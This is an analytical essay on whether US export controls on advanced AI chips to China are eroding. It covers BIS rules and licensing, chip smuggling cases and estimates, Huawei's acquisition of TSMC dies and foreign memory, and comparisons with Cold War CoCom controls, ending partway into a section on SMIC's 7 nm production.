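# Chip smuggling, Huawei's chips and the Cold War record: are export controls on China eroding?

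## What the chip controls and CoCom forbade, and the exceptions each allowed

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit how many advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips China can buy and how many it can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and decides on licences. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several leading makers of chipmaking machines, have added their own controls. The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

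Restricted chips have still reached China, and Chinese firms now produce their own AI chips. Some of this is leakage, meaning controlled goods or know-how reaching the target despite the rules, and some is trade that the rules did not cover at the time or that a government chose to permit. Telling these apart requires knowing what an AI chip is and what each rule forbade.

### What goes into an AI chip

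Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The foundry prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon and cuts it into dies, each carrying one chip's circuits. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China. The industry labels each generation of chipmaking with a process node, such as 7 nanometres (nm) or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits.

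Foundries print circuits with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints much finer lines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. A foundry with DUV machines can still make 7 nm chips by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser exposures, but this takes more steps and spoils more chips.

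Besides a processor die, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory stacked in layers, because a fast processor sits idle if data arrives too slowly. In *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher put the speed at about 25 gigabytes a second with ordinary memory and 3.35 terabytes a second with modern HBM. Three companies supplied practically the whole HBM market in 2023: SK Hynix (53%), Samsung (38%) and Micron (9%). In the last step, a packaging plant mounts the die and its memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

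Export controls can restrict finished chips, foundry services, chipmaking machines, design software or memory. A shortage at any one of these points is enough to limit output. For example, chip dies without memory are useless for training AI models.

### How the rules tightened

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. TSMC went on making Huawei's processors in Taiwan because they contained too little American content to be covered by the listing. In May 2020 BIS introduced a foreign direct product rule that required an American licence for chips Huawei had designed if a foreign factory used American technology or tools to make them. BIS extended the rule in August to nearly any chip meant for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company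 in September. Because practically every advanced foundry uses some American machines, BIS could now forbid a Taiwanese company's sale to a Chinese buyer.

The rules of October 2022 moved from one company to a whole country. They restricted finished AI chips, design software, the machines for making advanced chips (14 or 16 nm and below, for processors), and the components from which China might build such machines itself. For finished chips, BIS needed a line between an AI chip and an ordinary one. It drew the line with two numbers, and a chip had to reach both before it needed a licence. One was the speed of the chip's connection to other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was total processing performance (TPP):

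$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

The limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 (312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the 312 multiplied by 16), so it needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800, the same processor with a slower connection, and later slowed the connection on its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. Both were legal to sell in China. CSIS judged that BIS had put too much weight on connection speed and too little on the possibility that a buyer might use more of the weaker chips.

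In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The controls now covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 at any density, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to discourage diversion, in which a permitted buyer sends goods on to a forbidden one, often through a third country.

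Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the new line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia did redesign a chip, the H20, and the control took about a year and a half to arrive. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both thresholds of the lower tier. It has 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, so it is good for running finished models but poor for training them.

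In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E, a version of high-bandwidth memory that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered, and of everything newer. Huawei's best AI chips still relied on HBM2E from Samsung. The same package extended American jurisdiction to chipmaking machines made abroad, in some cases because they contained a single American chip, and added 140 companies to the Entity List. SMIC had joined an advanced plant to an older, unrestricted one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so BIS included a provision telling sellers to treat plants with such a link as one.

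Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One made foundries presume that an advanced die was for a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Controls on finished chips were at their strictest in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, citing its memory and connection speeds.

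### How they loosened, and what China then bought

The H20 ban lasted about three months, while smugglers kept bringing better chips into China. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

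A much larger concession followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. It has the same computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times the H20's. Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, with an H200 counting as about one and an H20 as about a seventh.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms in January. BIS would judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The Washington Examiner's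 *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that the volume sold to China is capped at half of what the seller ships within the United States, and that the government takes up to 25% of revenue. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said "very few" had shipped, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By then China was partly responsible for the delay. Beijing didn't let in the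 first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, until August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a disclosure of 19 November, gives the fullest count of licences. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. If most of the approved chips are H200s, they equal roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents.

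Actual sales are far smaller. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That is about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion. Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

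AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Either the stockpile is smaller than those two people believe, or Nvidia has yet to book most of it as sales. The lower range better fits the deliveries AsiaOne describes, about 10,000 chips to each of several large internet companies. The United States has therefore licensed several times more computing power than China has let in, and Chinese import approvals currently restrict supply more than US licenses do.

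While H200 sales stalled, BIS stopped Chinese companies from freely renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. American policy in late 2026 is therefore looser on selling chips to China than it was in April 2025, but stricter on renting them out.

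### CoCom's lists and its exceptions

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, with Australia joining near the end, and no single government ran it. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compare the two sets of controls and describe CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty because some governments preferred not to advertise that they discriminated against Soviet-bloc trade. CoCom had no power to punish violations, and each member wrote the common lists into its own law and policed its own firms. This is how a Japanese and a Norwegian company could sell advanced milling machines to the Soviet navy's suppliers in the 1980s.

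CoCom kept a weapons list, a nuclear list and an industrial list for dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military applications). The industrial list, which caused most of the argument, included computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. A related body, ChinCom, applied controls to China. In the 1970s American officials came to think that guarding finished products was the wrong approach. The Bucy Report, which the Pentagon commissioned and published in 1976, recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how instead. BIS followed similar logic when it restricted chipmaking machines along with chips.

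CoCom's national delegates met in Paris, usually every week, and spent much of their time on exceptions. For less sensitive items on the industrial list, a government could license a sale itself and report it afterwards. For the rest, it had to submit the case to the committee, with details of the buyer and the intended use, and any member could block it. Requests rose from a few hundred a year in the 1960s to well over a thousand a year by the late 1970s, as détente (the easing of tension between the superpowers) made trade with Moscow politically acceptable. Members approved the great majority. The United States pressed hardest for strict lists but also used exceptions the most, largely because it sold the most computers.

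Critics of this period most often cite a sale by the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont, whose machines ground the tracks of miniature ball bearings to extremely fine tolerances. Such bearings went into the gyroscopes that guide missiles. Soviet buyers first ordered the machines around 1960. The Commerce Department was ready to approve the sale, but the Pentagon objected and the Kennedy administration stopped it. In 1972 the Nixon administration licensed more than 160 of the machines, partly because European and Japanese firms could supply something similar. Critics later blamed the grinders for the improved accuracy of Soviet missiles. That is doubtful, because the missiles they usually named were already in flight tests by 1973, before most of the machines could have been in use. The case does show that a government can refuse a buyer a machine and then license the same machine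 to the same buyer within twelve years, with no smuggling involved.

Exceptions could also shrink again. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped supporting general exceptions for the Soviet Union in 1980 and kept to that for most of the decade. CoCom closed in March 1994, after the bloc it was set up to contain had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and leaves each licence to the government concerned. An exception under CoCom needed the consent of all the members, whereas an H200 licence needs only Washington's. Washington can therefore tighten the present controls, or trade them away, more quickly than CoCom's members could.

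### Leaky and eroding

A control regime leaks if forbidden goods get through, and it erodes if it holds the target country back less over time. Erosion can happen because leakage grows, the target makes its own substitutes, or governments grant more exceptions. A regime can leak for decades without eroding. Suppose smugglers bring China 100,000 chips in one year and 200,000 in the next, while American companies go from installing two million to installing eight million. Leakage would have doubled, but China would still have fallen further behind.

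Four quantities help to tell the two conditions apart, provided each has a figure for more than one date:

- The share of supply that leaks, meaning smuggled chips as a fraction of all the computing power China obtains. Counts of arrests and seizures are a poor stand-in, because they also rise when policing improves.
- The target's own production. This should leave out chips whose dies or memory came from abroad in breach of the rules, since those belong under leakage.
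- The exceptions that governments grant. Licences, sales and deliveries need separate counts, as the H200 figures show.
- The technology gap that results, in years or as a ratio of computing power. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Pentagon, estimated that the controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

The technology gap matters most, but its causes are the hardest to identify. Lind and Mastanduno, for instance, attribute the Soviet lag mainly to poor absorption, meaning that the Soviet Union was bad at using, copying, spreading and improving the technology it obtained. A gap may persist for reasons unrelated to export controls, and it may close while the controls are still slowing the target country down.

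## Nvidia chips diverted to China through third countries

Smuggled Nvidia chips are usually first sold legally. A company in a permitted country orders servers (data-centre computers that typically hold eight AI chips each), tells the seller that it will use them itself, and takes delivery. Brokers then send the servers on to China, where dealers sell them fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

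### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with running such a route for servers made by Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment. The scheme allegedly worked like this:

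1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
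4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
5. The defendants filled rented warehouse space with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, for inspectors to look at.

The dummies allegedly stood in for the real machines during an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, and some did so again during an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers will not catch this, so somebody has to switch the machines on.

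Company-1, the alleged front company, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said that all of them reached China. They say at least $510 million of servers were diverted there in the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, so the total for the whole scheme is between the two sums. It is probably in the upper half of that range, because the indictment also alleges that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the whole smuggling trade by the research group Epoch AI, quotes that passage.

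These are all allegations. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself and that the company was cooperating with them. Liaw resigned from the board.

### Other cases, from suspicion to guilty plea

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, could be the second-largest smuggling case, but it may not have smuggled any chips. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage, or with a buyer somewhere else.

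The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 16 November that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that the investigation was now criminal. They announced no charges. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations, though they warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful.

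In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting servers built around the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then the mainland. Another 56 never left Taiwan. The prosecutors also described a rule that staff must visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, which may explain the size of the Japanese batch. At eight chips a server, the 74 that got through held about 590 chips. That is far fewer than in the Supermicro case, but the charges suggest that the trade continued after American investigators had closed in on larger operators.

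American prosecutors have kept bringing cases too. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, whom a grand jury had charged with smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Two other sets of charges allege a plan to ship chips through Thailand and a conspiracy among four people living in the United States. By mid-November the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds much the same elements across the American prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, Southeast Asian transit points and relabelled goods.

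Admitted quantities are far smaller than alleged ones. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The only entry tied to a guilty plea is for Hao Global, a Texas company, and covers 1,776 H100 chips.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so Epoch AI estimated the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result to get a range. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, and about a third of China's.

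The simulation combines two estimates, one from each end of the route. The diversion estimate starts with the list of cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the list rests on one untested indictment and one gap in an inventory. Epoch AI discounts both. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, and it allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It then scales the result up for cases that nobody detected:

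$$\text{total smuggled} = \frac{\text{confirmed cases}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

The detection rate matters more than anything else here. As an illustration with a made-up starting figure, suppose investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled units:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is reasonable, and the Supermicro case fits it, but it only suggests that the rate is higher than for drugs, without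 showing how high. The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's resale estimate starts from the number of dealers in China. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it usually puts at 204 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The range for sales per dealer is nearly sixtyfold, so the result is imprecise, with a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

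The two estimates overlap a good deal. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be if they were independent, because several cases appear in the evidence for both.

The resale method comes largely from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who estimated 2024 smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, started from their figure to project smuggling in 2025. The table gives the central estimates from Epoch AI's comparison.

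| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models, with more H100s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024, then about as many Blackwells (Nvidia's next generation, which includes the B200 and B300) as older chips in 2025. The evidence for Blackwells is decent. The Supermicro indictment describes them, and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip on the Chinese grey market in mid-2025.

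This also explains most of the growth between the two years. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds while their total computing power tripled, because a B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100. Smugglers had an extra incentive from April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could then buy legally. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China over the next three months.

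So leakage very probably grew in absolute terms, although the intervals for the two years overlap. It is less clear whether it grew as a share of supply, because American companies were buying Blackwells in 2025 too, and Epoch AI gives the smuggled share of China's computing power only for the end of that year. Epoch AI has no estimate for 2026, when the US approved some H200 sales and investigators broke up several of the largest alleged networks. Both changes might have reduced smuggling.

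### Nvidia's response and the agency that enforces the rules

Nvidia long denied that chip diversion was a significant problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million of servers containing restricted chips had left for China in the preceding few weeks. Also in May, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice.

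In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data-centre operators track their chips, including their location. Customers choose whether to install it, so it does more to help honest operators find missing servers than to stop dishonest ones from diverting chips. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, and five days later the board announced a new committee on national security.

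On the day of the board's announcement, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips, or had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). No public evidence establishes what the company knew. The Taiwanese charges concern one manager, who prosecutors say authorised the release of the B300s. Nvidia has said it will work with Taiwan's authorities.

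BIS, which enforces the controls, is small for the job. Its fiscal year 2025 budget, which had to cover all controlled exports to every country, was about $191 million. That is well under half the value of the servers that allegedly went through Company-1 to China in a few weeks. For years BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. The government also says its fines in export-control cases are up eighteenfold from the Biden administration, but that figure covers all goods, so it is little evidence of stronger enforcement on chips.

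Inspections after delivery are easy to fool, so it makes sense to do more of the checking before the sale. The November 2026 licence requirement for AI chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries does this. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it chose these countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

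Smugglers can show forged papers to a licensing officer as easily as to a salesman. But an officer could also ask whether the buyer has room for the servers, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it was ordering. Of the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case, the 50 that passed through Indonesia would now need a licence to go there, but the eight that went through Japan would not. Smugglers will probably try other countries, and BIS seems to expect this. The rule allows the commerce secretary to add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

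### The Soviet collection effort

The Soviet Union also used front companies and third countries, but its government ran the operation. Each year the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production, gathered the defence ministries' requests for Western technology and assigned them to collectors. The best known was Directorate T, the science and technology branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence service, whose officers worked under cover in embassies and trade missions. In 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told Congress that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant Western items that the Soviet Union acquired.

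That percentage shows who obtained the items that arrived. It is sometimes used to measure how badly CoCom leaked, but it leaves out the items the controls blocked. A 1985 CIA paper gives a better indication of how many were blocked. Drawing on the Commission's own records, it found that Moscow issued more than 3,500 requests a year and satisfied about a third of them, at least in part. Western governments knew this largely because Vladimir Vetrov, an officer of Directorate T, had passed thousands of pages of documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. No comparable source on chip smuggling is public, so Epoch AI has to use a detection rate from tax evasion.

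One Soviet diversion closely resembles the Supermicro route. In 1983 Richard Müller, a West German dealer, obtained VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation, through a front company in South Africa. The United States had licensed the export to South Africa. The containers then travelled north towards Sweden, on their way to the Soviet Union. Customs officers seized some of them in Hamburg that November and others in Sweden. The Pentagon displayed the equipment as proof of how far Moscow would go to get machines that could help it design and make chips.

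The methods have hardly changed: a plausible buyer, a permitted country, false papers and a second shipment. The organisers have. The brokers in the American cases appear to be motivated by money, and their customers find them through an open market. However, US officials suspect that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects this, and Reuters could not verify the press reports, according to The Straits Times.

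The larger difference is in the quantities needed. Soviet engineers often wanted a single machine, with its manuals, to copy, and they built their own versions of several VAX models. Moscow also bought production equipment in larger amounts through hundreds of trading firms, but each of those machines went on producing for years. A smuggled AI chip adds only its own computing power. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and buyers need newer ones every couple of years to keep up.

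This makes leaks less damaging under the present controls than they were under CoCom. Even if customs officers had stopped nine out of ten attempts to obtain a VAX, the tenth could have given Soviet engineers a machine to copy. Stopping nine out of ten smuggled AI chips would deny China about nine-tenths of the computing power that smuggling brings it. Smuggling in bulk is also harder to hide, since it requires billions of dollars, rented warehouses and thousands of fake servers. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China about as much computing power by the end of 2025 as xAI, one of the leading American AI companies, had at the time.

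## Huawei's AI chips: dies from TSMC and production at SMIC

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The two models it sold in 2024 and 2025 were the 910B, which has one processor die, and the 910C, which has two of the same die in a single package. Huawei designs the die and SMIC can make it, but TSMC probably made most of the dies used in Ascends in those years, long after American rules had barred it from supplying Huawei.

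### The Sophgo orders

Huawei obtained the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* cites two unnamed people who said that Huawei gave Sophgo its design, which Sophgo passed to TSMC. Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own product. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the orders at about $500 million. A foundry sees a chip's layout, but it relies largely on the customer to say what the chip can do and who will use it.

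TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to study them, exposed the arrangement in October 2024 when it opened a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched a chip TSMC was making for Sophgo, according to South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. It also told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Sophgo denied ever having had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, which is hard to reconcile with the matching dies.

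In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced die is for a restricted AI chip.

That rule has a legal problem, because the worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has stopped enforcing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), warned BIS in August 2026 that a foundry might conclude it could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. As far as he knew, TSMC and the other foundries had kept to the rule. Taipei Times (2026) reported that a Republican and a Democratic senator had asked BIS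 in June to deal with custom chip orders from Chinese firms' subsidiaries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has testified that supplying a Chinese front company is illegal anyway. It was also illegal when Sophgo placed its orders, but TSMC apparently did not know that it was dealing with a front.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say they believe TSMC was still making Huawei's networking switches and server processors, some of them at 5 nm, for other shell companies. If so, Huawei gets those chips, and SMIC can use more of its own capacity for Ascends.

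TSMC has not paid a penalty. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so $500 million of wafers would allow the $1 billion fine that Reuters's sources mentioned in April 2025. The first SemiAnalysis article treated that fine as settled, but Moolenaar still called it "potential" in August 2026, and neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a settlement by early December. BIS has closed smaller cases. In June, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over about $72 million of shipments to Huawei, according to BIS (2026).

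### Two million dies or three million

CSIS published the first count in March 2025. Unnamed government officials had told it that TSMC made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million in April from its own supply-chain model, and gave a figure of "more than 2.9M" in September. The counts are compatible, since "more than 2 million" has no upper limit. Moolenaar's letter also mentions millions of dies, but it cites SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

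The number of dies can be compared with the number of chips Huawei shipped. The chip numbers below are from Patel and colleagues, who estimated the 2025 figure in September of that year.

| | Chips | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly 910Bs | 507,000 | at least 507,000 |
| 2025, 910Bs | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| 2025, 910Cs | 653,000 | 1,306,000 |
| Both years | 1,312,000 | about 2 million |

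Before losses, even the lower count roughly covers two years of production. But mounting two dies in one package often fails. CSIS estimated that 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 finished 910Cs, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Without losses they would yield a million, so CSIS was allowing for about a quarter to fail. At that rate, the 910Cs made in 2025 would have used 1.7 million dies, and the two years together about 2.4 million. A stock of 2.9 million would cover this with half a million to spare, but if the stock was only 2 million, SMIC would have had to make the other 400,000.

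By April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and 910C, and Patel and colleagues report that every one contained TSMC dies. Those samples are weak evidence about the chips Huawei assembled later in the year.

The shipment figures are uncertain. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's number. If Bloomberg's figures are right, the TSMC dies would have lasted well into 2026.

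### The memory stockpile

Huawei also stocked up on foreign high-bandwidth memory. CSIS thought Huawei had enough for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). SemiAnalysis estimates that China as a whole obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. BIS announced its memory ban on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung sent 7 million stacks between those dates, by Patel and colleagues' count. Buyers had months of warning from press coverage before the ban was announced.

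Selling this memory to China was legal until the deadline, but the 2020 rules generally prohibited selling it to Huawei. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei, so at least part of the stockpile counts as leakage.

Some memory also arrived after the ban. The rule covered loose memory stacks, but a finished chip containing them could still go to China if its processor was weak enough. SemiAnalysis describes a scheme in which Samsung's distributor CoAsia sold stacks to Faraday, a Taiwanese design firm, which had them packaged with a cheap 16 nm die and shipped to China. Buyers could then melt the solder and recover the memory. SemiAnalysis suspects the packagers used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easier. It believes this route closed after it exposed the scheme in 2025.

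A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025, but its own numbers do not quite support this. If a 910B needs four stacks, the chips in the table used about 8 million, leaving 5 million. Other Chinese chip designers may have used some of these, and packaging failures would have destroyed more. But 5 million stacks would be enough for the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026, so the stockpile may have lasted longer than SemiAnalysis predicted.

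### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips

SMIC has to make its most advanced chips with DUV machines. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

$$\text{line width} = k \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

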